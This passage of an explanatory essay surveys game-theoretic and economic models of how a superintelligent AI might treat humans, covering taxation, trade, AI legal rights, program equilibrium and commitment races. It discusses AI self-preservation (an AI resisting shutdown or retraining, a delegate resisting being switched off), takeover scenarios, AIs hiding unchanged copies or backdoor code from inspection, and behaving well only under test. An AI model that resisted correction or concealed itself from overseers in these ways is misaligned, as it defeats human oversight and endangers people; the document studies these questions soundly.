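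Anarchy can also break down when *m* is below 1, because fighting may leave the contenders too poor to survive. With *N* equal contenders, each spends a fraction *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*) of its resources on fighting. For two contenders, this is 33% when *m* is 0.5 and 82% when *m* is 0.9. With ten contenders and *m* at 0.5, it is 47%, and each starts with only a tenth of the resources. If contenders need a minimum income to survive, greater decisiveness or more contenders can push them below it.

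The model can also represent a superintelligence with a large advantage. Suppose the superintelligence gets ten times as much fighting power as its rival from the same resources, and each side chooses the level of fighting that leaves it with the most for production.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Superintelligence's share of resources | Rival's share | Part of its share the rival spends on fighting | Rival's remaining resources, as a share of the total |
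|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64% | 36% | 18% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% | 44% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 5% | 79% | 1% |

The rival keeps a substantial share when fighting is indecisive, even against an opponent ten times as effective. When *m* is 0.8, it still holds 5% of the resources, but it has to spend most of that on defence, which leaves 1% of the total. Humans who needed more than that to feed themselves would not survive. Better defences could therefore help them even without narrowing the gap in ability.

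### Whether an AI would create stronger delegates

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (2007) studied the opposite extreme from indecisive fighting, an economy they called the jungle, where a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without effort. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) adds an AI that wants only to make paperclips, an example Bostrom made famous. Agents in this economy cannot form coalitions. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes all the resources.

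But in Gans's model, the AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain some. It can rob the weakest humans first and use what it takes to become strong enough to rob the next. Suppose human strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, total resources are 1, and reaching strength *s* uses *s*²/4 of those resources. Each increase in strength then brings in more than it uses, so the AI goes on until it has robbed everyone and is left with 0.75. If reaching strength *s* uses *s*² instead, the AI stops at a strength of 0.5 because going further would use more than it brought in, so the stronger half of humanity keeps its resources.

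Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would soon be stronger than its creator and could take the creator's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI would therefore face the same problem with its specialist that humans face with the paperclip AI. If it understood this, it would never switch the specialist on. It could still create a research specialist, which would have no power to take anything, but it would have to get its resources from humans by voluntary trade.

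The paperclip AI might try to build a delegate whose only goal was to hand over what it seized. Gans replies that such a delegate could never be completely sure its job was done. It would keep gathering power in case it needed more, and resist being switched off in case its creator needed it again.

The argument treats betrayal as certain, but an AI might accept some risk. Suppose it has resources worth 10, and a loyal delegate would raise them to 100 while a disloyal one would take everything. Creating the delegate is better on average if the chance of loyalty is above 10%. If the AI expects humans to take most of its resources anyway, leaving it with 1, a chance above 1% is enough.

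Its main weakness, which Gans acknowledges, is the assumption that an AI must create a separate agent to grow stronger. An AI that could improve itself while keeping its original goal would have no such agent to fear, and would still take everything. Gans leaves open whether this is possible. If it is, a superintelligence would have good reason to find out how, because Bostrom expects almost any agent to try to keep its goals unchanged.

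## Trade, taxation and legal rights as reasons to spare the weak

Even if people have no allies and cannot retaliate, a superintelligence that wants things they produce could do better by trading with them or taxing them than by taking everything they own. The economist Henry Thompson models this idea in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). His superintelligence places no value on human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He weakens the humans' position in four stages and works out at each stage whether the AI still has a reason to hold back.

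### Punishment, competition, taxation and credit

At first, humans can still punish theft, for instance by fining the AI or limiting its electricity, but they will do so only if punishing the AI would harm them less than tolerating the theft. Suppose a theft would do them 8 units of harm. If punishing the AI would do them 3, it expects to be punished and buys its zinc, but if punishing it would do them 12, they do nothing and the AI steals.

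Next, Thompson supposes that humans can no longer punish the AI, but that equally strong superintelligences control neighbouring areas. People can move to an area where the local AI takes less. An AI that took everything would drive away the people who produce for it, so a patient one takes a smaller share to keep them. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This competition protects people only while they can leave and the superintelligences do not collude.

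If people have nowhere to go, a single AI can take whatever it likes. It may still prefer a regular tax, because people who lose everything have little reason to go on producing. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, s what it gets in each later round if it does so, and T the tax it could collect in every round instead. If δ is its discount factor, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

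δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

This has the same form as the condition for cooperation under grim trigger. Suppose S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1. If the AI seizes everything instead of taxing, it gains 6 now and loses 3 in every later round, so it prefers to tax if its discount factor is at least 6/9, or two thirds. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and seizing 19. At 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and seizing 11.

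Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns against designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make them less inclined to seek power. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

A patient AI might gain by limiting how much it taxes people. If people produced 10 units and the AI took 40%, it would get 4. If a guaranteed limit of 35% led them to produce 13, it would get 4.55. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that an AI that owned people would feed, heal and educate them as far as this raised their output. They would survive, perhaps in good health, but they would still be subjugated.

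In the last stage, the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because other AIs may soon claim the same zinc, so it has no interest in what they produce later. Thompson borrows from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa and supposes that people produce only enough for themselves, so robbing them isn't worth the effort. Since the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet, it can either ignore people or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If the zinc is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI pays when it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery.

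Either side could break this arrangement. People might keep the payment and not deliver, if doing the work would be worse for them than losing the little they have. The AI might force them to work, which Thompson's model does not allow at this stage but a superintelligence could presumably do. Refusing to produce also doesn't protect people if the AI wants their land, which already exists.

### If machines could replace people

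Taxation protects people only if the AI would get less without them. In Thompson's model, s is always smaller than T, because robbed people produce less and nobody else takes over their work. But an AI that removed people could put its own machines on their land. The next table shows how this changes the AI's choice when S is 10 and T is 4.

| Income per round after seizing everything (s) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI prefers to tax |
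|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | none |

If machines on the same land yield more than the tax, no amount of patience saves the people living there.

Machines also take resources to build, which can reverse the effect of patience. Suppose they would yield 5 per round, but building them uses 15. An AI that seizes everything and builds them has a net loss of 5 in the first round, then gets 5 in every later round instead of 4 in tax. It prefers this to taxation if its discount factor is above 0.9. An AI with a discount factor below two thirds robs people, one between two thirds and 0.9 taxes them, and one above 0.9 replaces them.

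Thompson concludes that full confiscation can happen only if humans cannot punish the AI, humans cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. Replacement by machines is an exception, and a very patient AI is most likely to choose it, as in the models of elimination.

### Comparative advantage and the price of sunlight

Thompson expects people to remain useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The gain depends on how much of one product each must give up to make another. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates this with the energy needed to make two products.

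| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

To make a video, the AI gives up four hamburgers and the human only one. Both therefore gain if the human makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

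Trading saves the AI 10 joules, so it is better for the AI than ignoring the human. But taking the human's 10,000 joules would bring it a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos. Trade would be the better choice only if resistance wasted more than 99.9% of the stolen energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 MIRI article *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disputes the belief that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence for that share to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would refuse, even though he would hardly notice the loss. To earn their sunlight through trade, humans would have to produce more with it than the superintelligence's own machines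 could. Comparative advantage does not guarantee this, because it describes how two parties should divide the work if they trade, not whether the stronger one should trade at all. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a superintelligence could also force people to produce what it wants without paying them.

*What About The Horses?* (Maxwell Tabarrok, 2025) compares humans facing AI with horses, which lost their work to engines and collapsed in number even though they must still have had a comparative advantage in something. Tabarrok answers that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so the two can specialise in different work. But in a discussion of his earlier essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he conceded that this is a plausible argument supported by history, not a mathematical deduction. He also agreed that people could be sure of finding work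 and still not earn enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise concludes that people would need some protection besides comparative advantage.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that whether an AI would do better to spare humans depends on which resource it is short of. Humans need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to let them starve and use all the energy itself. But humans don't need AI chips, so an AI short of chips could hire people for other jobs and save its chips for its most valuable work.

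Suppose a worker uses 10 units of energy a day to maintain a data centre. A robot could do the same work with 1 unit of energy, but controlling it would occupy a chip for the day. If a unit of energy is worth 1 to the AI and a day's use of the chip is worth 20, the robot costs the AI 21 and the worker only 10. The AI then does better to leave the worker enough energy to live on, even if it could take all the energy. If chips became so plentiful that a day's use was worth less than 9, the robot would be cheaper. Robots might soon become cheaper than workers if a superintelligence could build its own chip factories, or simple robots that needed no advanced chips. Salib and Goldstein note that progress could also help humans, for example if an AI short of energy developed fusion power and was then short of chips instead.

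Yudkowsky's conclusion also applies only to superintelligences that do not care about humans at all, a condition that readers discussed when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about humans would give up almost nothing by sparing them, but its reason for doing so would be its values rather than trade.

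### When the strong buy nothing from the weak

Comparative advantage works through prices, because weaker producers can charge less until someone buys from them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy without these price adjustments. Each agent, human or AI, divides its money between its own products and those of others. A dollar always buys the same benefit from a given seller. The total amount of money is fixed, so an agent that buys from others has to consider whether its money will come back.

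Two agents trade in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose there is one dollar in total, Bob spends all his money on Alice's products, and Alice gets a benefit of 1 per dollar from her own products. If she buys nothing from Bob, she ends up with the whole dollar and a benefit of 1 per round. If she spends all her money on Bob's products, she has only half the dollar on average, so her benefit per round is 0.75 if his products give her 1.5 per dollar, and 1.5 if they give her 3.

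An agent may therefore do best to avoid the most capable supplier. In one example, an agent gets a benefit of 9.8 per dollar from one supplier and only 1 from another. It still does better to spend all its money with the worse supplier, because that supplier spends half of its own money on the agent's products, while the better one spends only 1%.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. In every equilibrium, the AIs do not trade with the humans. The AIs have no reason to buy human products, so any money humans spent on AI products would never return to them. The humans therefore trade only with each other or provide for themselves, and get no benefit from the AIs' better products.

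This result depends heavily on the fixed benefit per dollar. If humans could cut their prices, a dollar would buy more from them and the AIs might become customers. The model also leaves out force, so the humans keep whatever they had. A real superintelligence that bought nothing from humans would lose no trade by taking their land.

### Contracts as an alternative to attack

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law to make trade possible. They begin with a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its owners want. They give the payoffs below, with the AI's first.

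| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to replace a misaligned system with one that serves it better. The AI has reason to resist, and governments would probably help the developer. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack.

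Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose the law let humans exploit an AI but made them leave it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise get. The AI would then obey, because fighting back would bring it only 1,000. Humans would keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If exploiting the AI brought humans only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work. They would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting, which would leave them with less than 3,000. Such a right would also only reduce humans' payoff, so the AI would expect them to revoke it.

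Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as a new vaccine for computing time.

Without enforcement, a sale has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma in the opening section, because each side would like to take what the other provides and give nothing back. Courts change the payoffs by making the side that breaks the contract pay. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side then gets 3 by keeping the contract and 2 by breaking it, so both keep it. The two sides can also trade again, while an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

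This calculation gives later sales the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only increase the number of sales needed. But with a constant discount factor δ, even an endless series of sales is worth no more than 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.99, this is 300, far below the 5,000 from an attack. For trade to be worth as much as an attack, δ would have to be at least 0.9994. With a hundred such sales per round, 0.94 would be enough.

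A more serious problem is that the model treats the gain from an attack as a single payment. If the AI could invest the 5,000 and earn 0.1% per round, it would get 5 per round, more than the 3 from a sale. Attacking would then be more profitable no matter how many sales peace allowed. As with taxation, trade protects humans only if the AI could not earn more by using their resources without them.

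Even when trade is worth more than attack, the game is a stag hunt, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If long-run trade is worth 6,000, each side should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights while AIs are still weak. Humans would then signal peaceful intentions by giving up AI labor they could have had for free.

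They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could replace the other with machines.

### How powerful the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, those within a wide range around human ability. Humans can control a weaker AI whether or not it has rights. A sufficiently powerful AI could defeat humans with almost no losses and would need nothing from them, so rights would give it no reason to cooperate. A moderately powerful AI would risk losses by attacking humans and would gain from trading with them.

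They expect this range to be wide. An AI would fall outside it only if it won so quickly that humans had no time to destroy what it wanted. Humans could make that harder with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI took over. This would hurt the AI more than it would hurt humans, because most ordinary computing uses other chips.

One objection is that property would help a moderately powerful AI become more powerful. It could buy computers, weapons or political influence, and attack once it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI would otherwise attack right away, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. But the delay could make the conflict harder for humans to survive. If they had a 50% chance of surviving a war now and a 10% chance of surviving one later, granting rights would improve their chances only if the resulting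 peace were more than about 44% likely to last.

To make the peace last longer, Salib and Goldstein would combine rights with duties. An AI would be barred from improving itself without human supervision and from investing in weapons, and it would have to disclose how it used its computing power. It would have no right to copy itself and no general right to privacy. The penalty for breaking a rule would depend on how much the violation could help the AI escape control, even if the violation had done no harm yet. Rights would make such penalties possible, because an AI that owned property would have something to lose. However, humans would need to detect violations by an agent that might understand the monitoring system better than they did. Contracts alone also cannot ensure that an AI would keep its promises once it was stronger.

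### Whether AIs would apply their own law to humans

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that AIs could have a reason to respect human property even if people had nothing left to sell, because AIs with different goals would need property law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected humans, robbing them could weaken the protection that AIs relied on. Hanson compares humans in such a world to retired people choosing a country to live in. Retirees no longer have much work to offer, so they care mainly that the inhabitants respect property.

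Salib and Goldstein give an example of how robbing one group can damage trade among others. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to these merchants could not recover it, and they became reluctant to do business with other Portuguese merchants. But the Inquisition had little reason to stop, because it kept the property and the damage fell mostly on others.

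Suppose trade among AIs is worth 1,000 and human property is worth 20. If robbing humans made AIs trust one another less, and their trade fell by more than 2% as a result, they would lose more than they gained. AIs could try to prevent this loss of trust by agreeing that only AIs can own property. They would then have little reason to see the robbery as a threat to themselves. Many human societies have protected their citizens' property while enslaving other people, which suggests that a legal system can survive such exclusions.

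Weaker AIs might still object to the rule. In the coalition model of the previous section, players refuse to join an attack if they would be the next victims. An AI that had fallen behind might similarly fear that the stronger ones would exclude it after excluding humans. Its support would help humans only if the stronger AIs needed its cooperation. The stronger AIs could also win it over by guaranteeing its property, if it had good reason to believe them.

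## How AIs that can read one another might keep agreements

A promise is easier to believe if others can see how the party making it decides what to do. People cannot show each other how they decide, but an AI is software that another program may be able to read. Two AIs might therefore cooperate even if they met only once and no court could punish a betrayal.

### Programs that look for a copy of themselves

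In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's code before it cooperates or defects. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player that submitted any other program would face one that defects, so it would get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium of the new game. Defecting no longer helps because a player cannot change its own move without also changing its opponent's.

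Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The folk theorem gives a similar result for repeated games, but it requires patient players, and these programs do not. The outcomes can be just as unequal as in repeated games. If the superintelligence could get more than 3 from mutual defection, it would still reject equal terms.

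Cooperating only with exact copies is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program that does this would defect against a version of itself with one extra comment in the code. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that AIs working for different owners might unavoidably have different code.

### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would work out what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

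It is harder to see what two FairBots would do, because each needs a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their rules. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Suppose a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true". Löb showed that the system can then also prove X itself. For two FairBots, A and B, the argument runs as follows:

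1. Let X be the statement that A and B both cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of X, B could use it to prove that A cooperates, and A could use it to prove that B cooperates. Their rules would then make both of them cooperate.
3. So if there is a proof of X, X is true. This follows from the two programs' rules, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X. Both programs find a proof, and both cooperate.

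The argument depends only on the programs' rules, so A and B can be written in different programming languages. They can even use somewhat different systems of logic.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule seems friendlier than FairBot's. The four steps above also work if X is the statement that both defect, because each program is now looking for a proof of defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also show, in results checked by computer, that FairBot exploits this program.

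Real programs must also stop searching for proofs at some point. In an example from Critch and colleagues, the friendlier program faces an opponent that always defects. If it considers only proofs of up to 10 characters, it finds no proof that the opponent will defect, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds one and defects. Two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if their limits are high enough.

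FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, although it could gain by exploiting them. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that happens not to make its host seriously ill, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

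They answer "no, not yet" when asked whether sufficiently rational agents would therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because their result assumes that the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability, and because the search for a proof could take impossibly long.

A quicker method is for each program to simulate the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that resembles tit for tat, although the players meet only once. In one version, the program cooperates immediately with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would act against it, and does the same. Two such programs keep simulating each other until one simulated program cooperates immediately. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up the chain until both players cooperate. Against this program, a player that always defects gets 5 in 1%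 of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04, while a cooperator gets 3. With three players the method breaks down, because each simulation would start 1.98 new ones on average and the process might never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that even with two players, this method cannot produce all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### A dictator game with published strategies

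Each player in these games can hurt the other by defecting. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a more unequal game, in which a dictator has 60 units of a resource and either shares them equally or keeps them all. The recipient can do nothing about it. However, every player's strategy is a short public document in plain English, and the dictator's choice can depend on the recipient's document. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

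Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles. A player that received *v* units scored the natural logarithm of 1 + *v*, so each extra unit was worth less than the one before. Sharing gave each player a score of 3.43, while taking gave the dictator 4.11 and the recipient 0. Choosing to share therefore lowered the dictator's score by 0.68 and raised the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

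| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but not too generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows norms of reciprocal cooperation | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
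| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with one another | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's choices depend in a complex way on whom it faces | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Only the top three strategies were undominated. For each of the other six, another strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. But if everyone else were Selfish, no player could gain by choosing a different strategy.

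Two of the three best strategies did not cooperate with each other, although both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. Cooperation coalition takes from players who are generous to everyone, because their generosity rewards selfishness. Chivalry protects such players by taking from anyone who would exploit them. Each strategy therefore punishes the other for following its own rules. Over the two rounds they play against each other, each scores 4.11 instead of the 6.87 it would score if both shared. Glass suggests that milder punishments would reduce this loss, but the game allows only sharing equally or taking everything.

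The choice of judge made little difference, since two other language models agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. But the judges may have favoured cooperation. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, and the model chose sharing. Unlike FairBot's cooperation with itself, which follows from a proof, Mirror's depended on how the model interpreted its document.

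### Why sharing depends on diminishing returns

In this game, both players can expect more if they always share than if they always take, because having half of the resources is worth more than half as much as having all of them. Suppose the value of resources is the square root of their amount, and having everything is worth 1. Half is then worth 0.71. If the two players are equally likely to be the dictator, each can expect 0.71 when both always share, but only 0.5 when both always take, since each then has an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

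An agent that valued every unit equally would get 0.5 either way, so it would gain nothing from mutual sharing. Glass varied the value of half the resources, which was about 0.84 in the main tournament, and found that selfishness prevailed when that value was below 0.5. At 0.55, fewer than one player in a thousand was still selfish.

The paperclip AI in earlier sections would be a poor partner by this measure, because it values the billionth paperclip as much as the first. A superintelligence whose goals could be largely satisfied would be a better partner. Glass mentions that computing could also have diminishing returns, if each additional computer helped less than the one before.

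The tournament also made every strategy the dictator as often as the recipient. A superintelligence dealing only with humans might expect to be the dictator almost every time. With square-root values, it would prefer a world where everyone takes to one where everyone shares if its chance of being the dictator were above 71%. Diminishing returns would then not be enough to protect humans, and the superintelligence would also need another reason to share, such as the possibility of meeting something stronger.

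### Changing goals to earn trust

An AI could also make itself trustworthy by changing what it wants. Bostrom suggested that an AI might make keeping its commitments a final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They expect an AI to change its goals if doing so serves its present goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe the change.

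Suppose an AI would gain 5 from Alice's help and promises her something it values at 2 in return. Once she has helped, the AI would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this, so she refuses. If the AI first changes its goals so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 3, it will give her the reward. Once Alice can see the change, she helps, and the AI gains a net 3 by its original goals.

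Two AIs can do the same for each other by merging their goals. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one AI wants only paperclips and the other only thumbtacks. Both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, so neither has a reason to betray the other. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each AI had an even chance of winning, each could expect to end up with 40%. By merging, they could devote 50% to each product.

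A merged AI may later agree to changes that its original self would have hated. Suppose the two AIs meet a third that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They might agree, because the extra thumbtacks would make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip AI would then be working to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by committing in advance to refuse any change that would be bad by its original standard. But a partner that wanted thumbtacks might worry that the AI could later give up its new goals.

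Once AIs can prove that they are honest, they may have little choice but to do it, because others will suspect any AI that refuses. Proving its honesty can leave an AI worse off. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An enemy will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it cannot tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak. If the castle is worth 100 and a raid does damage of 10, the AI loses 50 on average when it is known to be honest, but only 10 when the enemy thinks it might lie.

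AIs could sometimes avoid relying on a single promise. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a web page by MIRI researchers on the If Anyone Builds It site, suggests that two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third that both trusted. They would gradually give it power until it could carry out their agreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options and check each step before taking the next. Two AIs could do this by adding code that rules out certain strategies. In some games, however, there is no sequence of steps that both players would willingly complete.

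### Hidden code, hidden copies and early threats

All these methods depend on each side seeing the code that will make the decisions. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. The proof covers equilibria in which players do not choose their programs at random. Testing a program from outside can also leave its real behavior hidden, because an AI that can tell a test from a real situation could behave well only in tests.

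Partial information can be enough for cooperation if it is hard to fake. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight programs incomplete information about their opponents. When programs required 80% confidence that they faced a suitable partner, full cooperation was impossible if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity, but became an equilibrium at 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

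An AI that had really changed its goals could still be dangerous. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that hides something like a computer virus near its own code to restore its old goals later. After the change, the AI would not want those goals back, so it would have to search itself for traps left by its former self. Its partners would trust it less because they might also miss a trap.

An agreement would also have to cover copies. An AI could show its code to a rival and agree not to attack, but keep an unchanged copy running on computers the rival did not know about. Inspecting the first copy would not reveal the second. The two sides would need to account for all the computers that could run such a copy, which could be harder than reading a program.

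Even perfect transparency would not prevent conflict over the terms of an agreement. Suppose two AIs have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One of them changes its goals so that it cannot accept less than $80. If the other sees this before making a commitment of its own, it does best to take the remaining $20. But if both make the same change, both get nothing. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps even before it has read the other's code. AI safety researchers call this a commitment race.

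This is a version of chicken. If the AIs split the money equally when neither commits, and each must decide without seeing the other's choice, then in the equilibrium where both randomize, each commits 60% of the time. Both get nothing 36% of the time, and each averages $32, compared with $50 from an equal split.

An AI could discourage such demands by making itself unwilling ever to give in to blackmail, but it is hard to decide what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that a demand for $80 looks like blackmail, while a demand for $50 seems reasonable, as does a café's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays. Two AIs that defined blackmail differently could each see the other as the blackmailer.

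### Whether humans could take part

Humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to use these methods. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that humans would therefore be left out, even if superintelligences could make reliable agreements with one another. It imagines a laboratory negotiating with an AI it can still shut down. A reckless competitor is two months from building another AI, which would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory could let its AI grow into a superintelligence in return for a promise to use a large share of the universe's resources for humanity's benefit. Both sides would gain if the AI kept its promise.

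The MIRI researchers expect the AI to break its promise. They think human honour is a product of evolution that an AI would probably not share, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for cheating. The AI might be able to bind itself, but the laboratory could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake, and it could not trust tools the AI supplied for checking. An immature AI might make the promise sincerely and still be wrong about what it would do as a superintelligence, much as adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four.

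They compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it does not, so the buyer should pay only if it is more than 80% likely to work. But a seller who realises that the buyer cannot tell working cars from broken ones will offer the broken ones. Similarly, if humans would release an AI whether or not its promise was genuine, the AI would gain nothing by making it genuine. FairBot gives its opponent a reason to cooperate because its move depends on what the opponent will do. Humans who could not predict the AI would be more like the cold virus, in that they would give the AI no such reason.

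Duclaux and colleagues prove a result that both supports and limits this argument. In any equilibrium their proof covers, a player that can change its behaviour unseen makes its best reply to what the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma that reply is always to defect, but in the stag hunt the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. Humans could therefore still make deals with an AI they could not read, provided it would want to keep its side when the time came.

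That is more realistic for a weaker AI, and the MIRI researchers accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. Recent proposals for deals with misaligned AIs, such as Salib and Goldstein's contract rights, accordingly concern AIs that cannot yet easily defeat humans. Developers could offer such an AI a reward for revealing its real goals or helping to make other AIs safe. If the AI had to act first and developers could check its work before rewarding it, they would not need to predict what it would do as a superintelligence.

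The AI would then have to trust humans. Suppose it has a 10% chance of escaping human control, values escape at 100, and gets nothing if it fails. It would prefer a reward worth 20 only if it thought humans were more than 50% likely to deliver it. Their record might not reassure it. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they had no intention of paying. The MIRI researchers object to this practice. They oppose relying on a superintelligence's promises, but they think people should keep the deals they make with AIs.

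## What one defector does to a group that cooperates

Most of the agreements discussed so far involve two parties, and either can respond to a betrayal without hurting anyone else. In a larger group, the members may have no response that affects only the defector.

Suppose ten players, human or artificial, share a fund. Each round, every player can contribute 1 unit. The contributions double in value, and all ten players share the result equally, including any who kept their unit. If everyone contributes, 10 units become 20 and each player gains 1. If one player defects, 9 units become 18 and everyone receives 1.8, so the nine contributors gain 0.8 each and the defector gains 1.8. A contributor gets back only 0.2 of its own unit, so it would always do better in that round by keeping it. But if everyone reasons this way, no one contributes and all ten players gain 0.

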